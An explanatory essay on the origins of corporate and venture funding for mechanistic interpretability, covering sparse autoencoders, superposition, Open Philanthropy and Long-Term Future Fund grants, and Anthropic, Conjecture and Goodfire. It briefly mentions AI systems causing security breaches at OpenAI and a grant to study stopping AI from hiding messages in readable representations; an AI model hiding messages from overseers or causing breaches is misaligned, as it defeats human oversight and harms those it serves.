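# What prompted companies and venture investors to fund AI interpretability in 2024 and 2025

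## What interpretability is and how to tell what prompted its funding

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces its outputs. Its mechanistic branch studies a model's internal parts and computations, rather than only relating inputs to outputs. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies put large research budgets into that branch, and venture investors began to fund startups that build on it. Perhaps philanthropists who worried about AI safety had paid for the early research and the companies and investors followed them, or perhaps the companies and investors had commercial reasons of their own and would have funded it anyway.

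The main commitments come from three AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from the backers of Goodfire, a San Francisco startup. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, mapped part of the inside of a commercial model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Later that week, Anthropic let the public talk to an altered version of the model. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) and Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) followed within ten weeks, and Google DeepMind (2025) released a sequel to *Gemma Scope*. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced Goodfire's first round of investment. Goodfire announced the two later rounds in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

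| Date | Who paid | What for | Sum | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Anthropic | Research on the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet | Not public | Templeton and colleagues |
| Same week | Anthropic | Golden Gate Claude, a 24-hour public demo | Not public | Anthropic |
| 6 June 2024 | OpenAI | Research on the internals of GPT-4 | Not public | OpenAI |
| 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope, free research tools for the Gemma 2 models | Not public | Google DeepMind |
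| 15 August 2024 | Lightspeed Venture Partners (lead) and others | Goodfire, seed round | $7 million | Deng |
| 17 April 2025 | Menlo Ventures (lead), Anthropic and others | Goodfire, Series A | $50 million | Goodfire |
| 19 December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2 | Not public | Google DeepMind |
| 5 February 2026 | B Capital (lead) and others | Goodfire, Series B | $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation | Goodfire |

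### Black boxes, features and superposition

Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network does its task well. They don't specify what it should do in each case. OpenAI contrasted networks with cars, which engineers can design, assess and fix using the specifications of their components, whereas a trained network has no such components. People call a network a black box because, as Anthropic wrote in October 2023, researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs but don't know why that arithmetic results in the network's behaviour.

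Researchers can record every intermediate number, or activation, that a network computes while processing an input, but these numbers are hard to interpret. The natural approach is to study one neuron at a time, and it mostly fails. Anthropic gave the example of a single neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out an explanation, which earlier researchers had only guessed at, for why a network would mix things up like that. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. For example, if a text is in French, the activations move some distance along the "French" direction. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions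 that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, by letting the directions overlap.

When features overlap, activating one makes its neighbours look slightly active too, which researchers call interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features rarely appear together. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored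 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In an opposite pair, two features share one number line, so that a positive number signals the first feature and a negative number signals the second. The reading is wrong only when both are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a decoder that can set negative numbers to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they get rarer, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each.

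These results came from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can also respond to several features even when the network keeps those features at perfect right angles, if the feature directions don't line up with the neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model does store features in superposition, researchers have to extract them without knowing beforehand what they are. For the 2024 results, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. In the 2023 work, Anthropic used an SAE to turn a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

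An SAE has two steps. The encoder takes the activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i}$ and $b^{enc}_i$ are numbers learned in training, and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations. It multiplies each feature's direction $\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}$ by that feature's strength and adds everything up, plus a constant:

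$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible, on average over many inputs. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the loss for one set of activations is:

$$\text{loss} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}\|_2\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature in proportion to its strength and is scaled by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of the feature's direction, $\|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_{i}\|_2$, because training could otherwise lower the penalty simply by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

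For example, a model might have two activations and three features, "mentions a dog", "is in French" and "contains code", with the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), each of length one. In this example, the encoder uses the same three directions, the constants are zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

Suppose the next text is in French, with strength 5, and has no dog and no code. The activations are 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4). The encoder computes −3 for dog, 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 for French and 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4 for code. ReLU sets the two negatives to zero, leaving (0, 5, 0). The decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4), which matches the activations exactly. The error is 0 and the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the loss is 0.5.

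The decoder could rebuild (−3, 4) just as exactly from the strengths (1.2, 6, 1) (a bit of dog, a lot of French and a bit of code), so reconstruction alone can't separate the two answers. But the penalty for this second answer is 0.1 × 8.2 = 0.82, higher than for the answer with one feature, so training pushes towards the one-feature answer, which is also the one a person can read.

The SAE in this example is inaccurate when two features are active at once. For a French text about a dog, with both features at strength 5, the activations are (5, 0) + (−3, 4) = (2, 4). The encoder gives 2 for dog, 2 for French and 0 for code, and the decoder rebuilds (0.8, 1.6). The squared error is 1.44 + 5.76 = 7.2. The SAE finds the right two features, but at less than half their strength. Real models have far more dimensions, so their features can overlap much less than these three directions in a plane.

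The penalty also makes training slightly reduce true strengths. In the first case, a French strength of 4.95 would give a loss of 0.0025 + 0.495 = 0.4975, slightly below the 0.5 for a strength of 5. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, therefore used a fixed penalty for each active feature, regardless of its strength, and had the SAE ignore any feature below a learned threshold.

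Once researchers have identified a feature, they can also hold it at an artificially high or low value while the model runs, which is called feature steering. Anthropic used this method to make Golden Gate Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in response to almost anything.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the features. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no agreed measure of a good SAE. Two years later, Shi and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. The network may also never use a feature that people can describe well. To show that a feature matters, researchers have to change it and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Companies and investors in 2024 were therefore funding a promising method that still had a lot to prove.

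### Four kinds of money

The method was also expensive. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, used over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 large language model) took, and saved about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations. They noted that such costs limit research outside industry. Anthropic estimated that finding a full set of features in Claude 3 Sonnet with its 2024 technique would take vastly more computing than training the model had. Donors could pay for ideas and for experiments on small models, but it seems unlikely that they would have paid for work on this scale.

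A grant gives the donor no ownership or financial return. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A corporate research budget pays for a company's own staff and computing, and companies rarely publish the figure, so five rows of the table have no sum. Ordinary venture investors buy shares in startups hoping to profit. Mission-motivated investors also buy shares, but partly to reduce risks from AI.

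Motives are harder to separate than sources of funding. In 2023 Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability one of its longest-term bets on AI safety, and in the same paragraph it hoped the work would bring the reliability that business customers need. A company can decide on its own to spend its money on safety, so a safety motive behind a corporate budget is not evidence that a philanthropist was involved.

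### The seeding argument and its rival

The seeding argument is that grants from AI safety philanthropists created the interpretability field that companies and investors later funded. In its strong form, there would have been no field to invest in without those grants. In its weak form, the grants only made the field start earlier or grow larger.

The strong and weak forms need very different evidence. The strong form fails if company-paid researchers would have found a method worth investing in on their own. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, since any grant that kept a researcher at work presumably added something. The amount matters more, and it could range from a few months to ten years, or from a handful of people to most of the field. Goodfire wrote in 2026 that interpretability would not exist without basic research, but this is weak support for the strong form because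 companies can also pay for basic research.

The rival view is that commercial motives were enough. Lightspeed's *Goodfire* (2024), the lead seed investor's own account, makes a business case that does not involve donors. A programmer can fix ordinary software by changing one line, but fixing a language model means either retraining it, which is expensive and may disturb everything else, or rewording the prompt, which is trial and error. A tool that edits the model directly would be worth paying for, and more so if governments demand explanations of what AI systems do.

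Still, commercial hopes could explain why investors came in 2024, while grants explain part of why there was anything to invest in. If so, the rival view and the weak form are both right. The rival view conflicts with the strong form, and that disagreement depends on whether companies would have paid for the early research when it had no product in sight.

### Four tests

The first test is the order of events, because whatever prompted a commitment must have come before it. This test is more useful for ruling out candidates than for confirming them. Goodfire's seed round became public two weeks after Gemma Scope, but investors usually agree on a deal some time before they announce it, so Gemma Scope was probably too late to influence them. Anthropic's May paper is a better candidate. Dates are also little help in identifying the deeper conditions for a deal. According to The Information's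 *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders talked several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The breaches may well explain why OpenAI was interested that summer, but they can't explain why Goodfire already existed as a company it could buy.

The reasons people gave at the time are the most direct evidence, but also the most polished. An investor's announcement is marketing for both the startup and the investor. Lightspeed credited recent results from major AI labs, but in the same post it called Goodfire's product critical infrastructure and asked engineers to apply for jobs. People also give different reasons to different readers. Deng opened with business leaders whose AI had misbehaved and closed with catastrophic risk. An announcement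 that doesn't mention philanthropy is weak evidence about whether philanthropy mattered, since a venture fund has no particular reason to thank a donor who paid for research years earlier.

The third test is to trace the funding history of people and methods. Hoagy Cunningham led one of the two 2023 papers that Lieberum and colleagues cite as the initial work on SAEs, and he later co-wrote Anthropic's May 2024 paper, so it is fair to ask who paid for the earlier work. But a researcher's past grant doesn't show that the grant was decisive, and the methods go back further than the grants. Shi and colleagues connect superposition to sparse coding and compressed sensing, citing references from 1996 and 2003, long before anyone used SAEs to look inside chatbots.

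The seeding argument depends on what would likely have happened without the grants, which no one can observe. The closest evidence is a team that reached the same result at about the same time without philanthropic money. If such a team existed, removing the grants would probably have delayed the field by months rather than prevented it from developing. Such a team would still be imperfect evidence, because it may have learned its methods from papers and colleagues that donors funded.

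## Who paid for the research before companies scaled it up

Donors paid for only a small part of the early work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the method that companies scaled up in 2024. Neuroscientists worked out the underlying mathematics, and researchers employed by Google and OpenAI developed ways to search networks for features. A venture-backed startup then made the first known attempt to use SAEs on a language model. Grants supported several members of the independent team that got the method to work in September 2023, but Anthropic was already pursuing the same idea and published its results a month later.

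### Neuroscientists, Google and OpenAI

Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the basic idea, sparse coding, in 1996 and 1997. They wanted to explain why neurons in the brain's first visual area respond to edges at particular angles. They had a computer learn a large set of patterns so that it could rebuild each small patch of a photograph from only a few of them. The patterns it learned looked much like the edges those neurons respond to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) treats the search for a language model's features as the same mathematical problem, with activations in place of photographs.

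In 2021, Olshausen, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun applied sparse coding to all the layers of a language model at once. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, is a well-known sceptic of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, so AI safety donors are unlikely to have prompted this work. Someone would evidently have tried sparse coding on language models without those donors. But the idea alone was not enough to get companies to scale it up, and none did for another three years.

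At Google, Chris Olah and colleagues developed feature visualisation, which starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step to make a chosen neuron as active as possible. The result is a picture of what the neuron responds to. Olah then moved to OpenAI, where he and others published a series of articles called Circuits in 2020 and 2021. A circuit is a group of connected features that together do a recognisable job, such as detecting curves in an image.

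The Circuits team tested its understanding of the curve detectors by writing a replacement by hand. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, described the result in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* (2021). Switching off the curve neurons lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and substituting the handwritten version recovered half of that loss, although the sample was so small that the true effect could be quite different. Christiano thought the team's series was probably the best example of the research he wanted to see.

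Tom McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind, which Google owns, trained simple classifiers to detect human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They found many of these concepts. McGrath later co-founded Goodfire.

Google and DeepMind didn't need donors for this research. OpenAI's case is less clear because it began as a nonprofit funded by donations, including from Open Philanthropy.

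### Open Philanthropy's grants

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI, at $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It wanted Karnofsky to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research, but did not mention interpretability.

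Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was for general support, so some of it may have reached Olah's team, but the Circuits work would probably have happened without it. The grant's three years were nearly over when the first Circuits article came out in March 2020, and OpenAI had other money, including $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in 2019. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said it was a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. By one account in the discussion, Sam Altman had offered Open Philanthropy the chance to join in and would not have minded a refusal.

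The grant also involved people with close personal ties. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties at the time. The Amodeis, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Such ties may have mattered more than any grant, but nobody can measure their effect on interpretability.

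Olah and others had founded Distill, the online journal that published both feature visualisation and Circuits. Open Philanthropy made a grant to support a prize in the journal's name for clear explanations of machine learning. In *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, Open Philanthropy wrote that clear explanations might make machine learning more interpretable over time, but that this was "not a major consideration" in its decision.

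Open Philanthropy first asked for interpretability research by name in 2021, in its public *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. It offered up to $1 million per project, over up to two years, for work in four areas, including interpretability. Olah wrote the interpretability section, in which he asked for progress towards turning trained networks into programs that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems that nobody had thought to test for.

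According to Olah, the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered by then had about 50,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Researchers understood InceptionV1, an image classifier, better than any other network, but they had worked out only about 30% of its neurons. Olah also asked for research on neurons that respond to several unrelated things and suggested superposition as a possible cause, about a year before Anthropic's toy models of superposition. He predicted that fully understanding one network might make society much more willing to invest in such research.

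The call is good evidence that Open Philanthropy took interpretability seriously before venture investors did. But Olah had developed this research programme at Google and OpenAI, and he was at Anthropic when he wrote it up for the call. Christiano, who had been less optimistic four years earlier, gave Olah much of the credit for championing the approach in the meantime. So Open Philanthropy got the ideas from companies, then paid academics and independent researchers to work on them.

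The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002, but not individual amounts. Six recipients appear to have won awards for interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Roger Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. If all 24 received equal amounts, these six received about $3.6 million in total. The call usually limited projects to $1 million each, which suggests the six received at most about $6 million.

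Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, received a further $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting large language models. Open Philanthropy later added $116,072 for Sam Marks to work in his lab as a postdoctoral researcher. It also gave Harvard $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study, among other things, whether language models internally represent the person using them. Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research between his time at Anthropic and his time at Google DeepMind, where he led the team behind Gemma Scope.

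Open Philanthropy recommended one of the larger grants, $737,000 over two years, for Atticus Geiger's group to do interpretability research, write course materials and run a mentorship program. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* dates the award to September 2024, four months after Anthropic published the features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet and too late to have contributed to anything in the first half of that year.

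These grants made academic interpretability larger and trained people whom companies could hire. None of them was for SAEs in particular.

### Anthropic's early investors

The case that AI safety funders paid for the early research looks stronger if it includes their investments. Anthropic announced two funding rounds before it published its work on superposition in September 2022. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety, led the first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a prominent donor to safety causes, led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million came from FTX and its affiliates.

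The investors in Anthropic received shares, so their funding was not philanthropy in the ordinary sense. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2024 its administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. By then a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing customers' deposits, so some of the money was arguably not his to invest.

These investors were mission-motivated, though, and some also made grants. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records that Tallinn gave $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to people who work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future. Within a few months, Tallinn had funded safety research through both donations and equity investments.

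Tallinn and Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic may have mattered more than all the grants together. In 2021, Anthropic had no product, and its founders had started it to work on AI safety. Ordinary investors might well have turned it down or offered much less. They quickly became more willing to invest after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by mid-2023 Google and the venture firm Spark Capital had both done so. Without Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, Anthropic might have started its superposition research a year or two later, or Olah might have continued it at another company. But Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested in the first round, so not all the early money came from people known for funding AI safety.

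This supports the weak form of the seeding argument only if "philanthropy" includes investment by people who could expect to profit from their shares. More accurately, investors who cared about safety took a risk that others might not have taken so early.

### Conjecture tries the method first

Conjecture, a for-profit startup in London, published its sparse autoencoder (SAE) results in December 2022. It had launched that April and raised about $10 million that year, mostly from commercial investment. Its backers included Sam Bankman-Fried, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

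Conjecture's founders wanted to do alignment research and thought selling products was the best way to pay for it. They had not chosen a product, but they listed interpretability tools or services among the possibilities. More than two years before Goodfire's seed round, then, venture investors had funded a company that might sell interpretability. Interpretability was a small part of a vague plan, and some of the backers probably cared about safety as well as returns.

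At Conjecture, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wanted to know whether an SAE finds the features that a network really uses or just other directions that rebuild the activations well. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so they made artificial activations from features they chose, which were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. For each data point, they added about five of these directions at random strengths. Then they trained an SAE on the sums without giving it the directions.

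To score the result, they took each true direction $\mathbf{F}_g$ and found the learned direction $\mathbf{D}_j$ closest to it. They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is the average over all $G$ true directions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j\,\cos(\mathbf{D}_j, \mathbf{F}_g)$$

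With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely even when it had several times more features than it needed, which slightly surprised the researchers.

The method did much worse on a real language model with 31 million parameters. The researchers didn't know this model's true directions, so they compared SAEs of different sizes with one another. They reasoned that two good SAEs should agree, because an SAE can be wrong in many ways but there is only one right answer. The agreement score never went above about 0.4. They also worried that extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model had, and they openly discussed whether to continue.

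Other researchers soon reproduced the artificial-data result, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* also released code for its replication, since Conjecture's own code was proprietary. An Anthropic researcher had already replied to Sharkey and his colleagues' results, saying that Anthropic had recently been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders.

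That reply is some of the best available evidence on what would have happened without the grants. Two investor-funded companies were trying to use SAEs to get features out of superposition at about the same time. If donors had given no stipends to independent researchers, Anthropic would very probably still have published its SAE results in October 2023. However, both companies had some connection to philanthropy, because their researchers exchanged these results on LessWrong, a forum that runs largely on donations.

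The Long-Term Future Fund gave Conjecture $72,827 in February 2023, two months after the SAE results came out, but the grant was for a two-day workshop with AI researchers in Japan, not for the SAE research.

### Cunningham and colleagues get it to work

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of mostly independent researchers, got much better results on real language models. Sharkey was one of them, and the group credits his earlier work at Conjecture with motivating theirs. They used Pythia models with about 70 million and 410 million parameters from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so a researcher with a stipend and some borrowed computing could do useful work at this scale.

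They began by testing whether people could make sense of the features. GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was very active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. For example, a feature for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. Another, which GPT-4 described as actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so that description didn't help predict the feature's activity. On average, the SAE features scored well above single neurons, random directions and the directions that two standard statistical methods found. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

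To check that the model used the features, they also changed some and looked at the effect. They gave the model a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone. The model should answer "Bob". They then ran it on the same sentence with Vanessa instead of Bob and saved the strength $\bar{c}_j$ of each feature. Finally, they went back to the Bob sentence and moved its activations $\mathbf{x}$ along a chosen set $F$ of feature directions $\mathbf{f}_j$:

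$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in F}(\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the feature's strength in the Bob sentence. If a feature has strength 1 for Bob and 4 for Vanessa, the formula adds 3 times that feature's direction and changes nothing outside $F$. If $F$ contains the features that represent the name, the model should respond as if the sentence had named Vanessa. The researchers needed fewer and smaller edits to change the model's answer by a given amount with SAE features than with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data.

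The SAEs also lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the SAE's version, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. The method also worked poorly on layers of neurons inside the network, where many of the learned features never became active. Anthropic's paper the following month succeeded on a layer of that kind.

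Both grantmakers and companies supported the group. Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and Logan Riggs had one from the Long-Term Future Fund. Hoagy Cunningham had been through MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing, and OpenAI gave credits for its models. A team at OpenAI had also developed the scoring method and discussed the experiments with the group.

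The fund's descriptions of three grants to Riggs and Cunningham do not mention SAEs. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists two grants of $40,000 to Riggs, under the name Logan Smith, in January and September 2022. One was for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, and the other was for studying how rewards shape the values that a system learns. Cunningham received $20,000 in October 2022 to research how to stop AI systems from hiding messages in representations that people can otherwise read. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so it also helped pay for these grants.

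The first grants for the SAE work itself are dated October 2023, the month after the paper came out. Riggs got another $40,000, Cunningham $35,923 and Aidan Ewart $7,929. Cunningham's grant was partly for drafting a paper on sparse coding, so the recorded date may be later than the work. Even so, the fund seems to have picked the researchers before anyone had settled on the method. It still contributed by giving them stipends with few conditions, which let them change direction after Conjecture's results. An employer might not have allowed that.

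### Who claims the credit

In the Long-Term Future Fund's report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues made the fairly bold claim that this work was quite similar to research Anthropic published later, and a precursor to the excitement about Golden Gate Claude. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, believed that Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported.

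An unnamed senior figure in technical AI safety read Zhang's draft and strongly disagreed. The critic pointed out that the two pieces of work came out at about the same time, and argued that Anthropic's was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on, while the independent results were inconclusive. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted to lacking the expertise to judge.

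The critic has the better argument about what prompted Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues published first, but only by a few weeks, and Anthropic had been working on autoencoders since about the time of Conjecture's post. The fund's claim is more reasonable as a claim about scientific credit. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), for instance, cites Conjecture, Cunningham's group and Anthropic together for the method.

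Open Philanthropy has been more modest. It describes what these grants were for and doesn't claim that they created a field. In an early 2025 advertisement to AI researchers, it listed science it was proud of having funded. The list included protein design, malaria and pandemic prevention but not interpretability, even though AI researchers would have been an obvious audience for a claim to have created that field.

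The other trail from donors to companies runs through the people Anthropic hired. At least four authors of its May 2024 paper had benefited from safety grants:

| Author | Earlier support | Date | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte MacDiarmid | Open Philanthropy award, sum not public | April 2022 | A project under the 2021 call |
| Monte MacDiarmid | $40,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, shared with Lisa Thiergart | 2023 or early 2024 | Turning finished research on steering models into academic papers |
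| Alex Tamkin | Open Philanthropy fellowship, about $230,000 if all ten fellows got the same | From 2020 | A PhD at Stanford, then on unsupervised learning |
| Alex Tamkin | $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to the nonprofit FAR AI, in two grants | From December 2022 | Joint work on interpretability and on a more interpretable kind of network |
| Callum McDougall | $125,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, shared with two others | May 2022 | Studying why networks develop separate modules |
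| Hoagy Cunningham | $20,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund | October 2022 | Research on hidden messages |
| Hoagy Cunningham | $35,923 from the Long-Term Future Fund | October 2023 | The SAE paper and further research |

Cunningham provides the strongest link, since he worked on SAEs first with donors' support and then at Anthropic. MacDiarmid's link is also relevant, because he and Thiergart had worked on steering language models by adding directions to their activations, which is close to how Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude. But they had already finished the main research when the fund gave them the $40,000, which went towards presenting it to academics.

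The other two links are weaker evidence. McDougall's grant was for a different question. Tamkin was already doing a PhD at Stanford when Open Philanthropy chose him as one of ten fellows from more than 380 applicants, partly for academic excellence, so he would probably have had a career in AI research without the fellowship. The later grants for his interpretability work, $50,000 and then $100,000, are better evidence that Open Philanthropy drew him towards the subject, but he may have chosen it before asking for money.

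The paper also had more than 20 authors, and the first two listed, Adly Templeton and Tom Conerly, are not among these four. Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability research, had previously worked at Google and OpenAI. Donors had helped train part of the team, but Anthropic could presumably have hired other people if these four had been unavailable.

How much the grants mattered depends on what recipients would have done without them, and the fund's managers sometimes wrote down their guesses. When Joseph Bloom applied for $50,000 to study the circuits inside another kind of network, Thomas Larsen expected that without the grant Bloom would look for other funding and then for a job at an AI safety organisation, which he probably wouldn't get because such jobs were so competitive. If that was typical in early 2023, grants kept some people in interpretability who would otherwise have left,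 when companies had few jobs for them.

The managers also worried that companies might profit from the research. When they discussed the grant to MacDiarmid and Thiergart, they noted that better steering could make AI systems more commercially viable and so speed up the development of more capable ones. Zhang and colleagues still thought the grant was probably right.

By the end of March 2024, the fund had decided to be stricter with applications for mechanistic interpretability. Its managers thought that other funders and employers no longer neglected the field as much, partly because of the fund's own grantees' results. Open Philanthropy kept funding the field, but its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, a call of about $40 million for AI safety research, asked for alternatives to SAEs, which it described as the most widely studied way to find features. It also noted that interpretability had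 so far had few real-world uses. Applications closed on 15 April, two days before Goodfire announced its $50 million round.

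## Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity paper and Golden Gate Claude, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers published *Towards Monosemanticity*, the result that led the company to scale up sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The paper applied an SAE to a very simple language model, a transformer with one layer. Nearly all chatbots use transformers, but commercial models have dozens of layers. "Monosemanticity" means having a single meaning, as most of the SAE's features did, unlike most of the model's neurons.

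Some of the features were for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Anthropic had a person rate how easy features and neurons were to interpret, without knowing which were which, and the features scored much higher. Different models also had largely the same features, so what researchers learned from one model might help them with the next.

Anthropic then had to make the method work on models many times larger. For the first time, the team felt that the main obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

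That is close to a request for funding, because spending more on chips and programmers is likely to bring more results when the remaining problems are in engineering. If a field needs a new idea instead, extra money may achieve nothing, and a student on a stipend could have the idea as easily as a company could. Anthropic already had the computing power and staff for training large models. It was also the only organisation that could do this work on Claude, because it keeps the model's parameters private.

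The researchers stood to gain from a bigger budget, and the claim was a bit too optimistic. When Anthropic announced the next result in May 2024, it acknowledged that the work had also carried a scientific risk, because large models behave differently from small ones and the technique might have failed.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published that result on 21 May 2024. They wrote that scaling SAEs had been a major priority for the team since the 2023 paper, because a method that worked only on tiny models could not do much for AI safety. They chose Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle of the three model sizes Anthropic then sold, and studied the same version that customers used.

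Anthropic trained the sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, where it expected to find the most abstract features. The activations came from the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. The residual stream is smaller than a layer of neurons, so training took less compute. A large model can also spread one feature over several layers, a problem that the 2023 model was too small to have, and using the residual stream partly avoids this.

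On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or part of a word). The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35% of it was missing from their version. Many features were also dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the SAE | Share that were dead | Features still working |
|---|---|---|
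| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

The largest SAE was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many working features. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in this model, a figure that seems to include the dead ones.

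To decide how to spend their computing, the researchers used scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the results of a large training run from many small ones. AI companies already used them to plan the training of language models. The computing $C$ needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features $F$ and the number of training steps $T$:

$$C \propto F \times T$$

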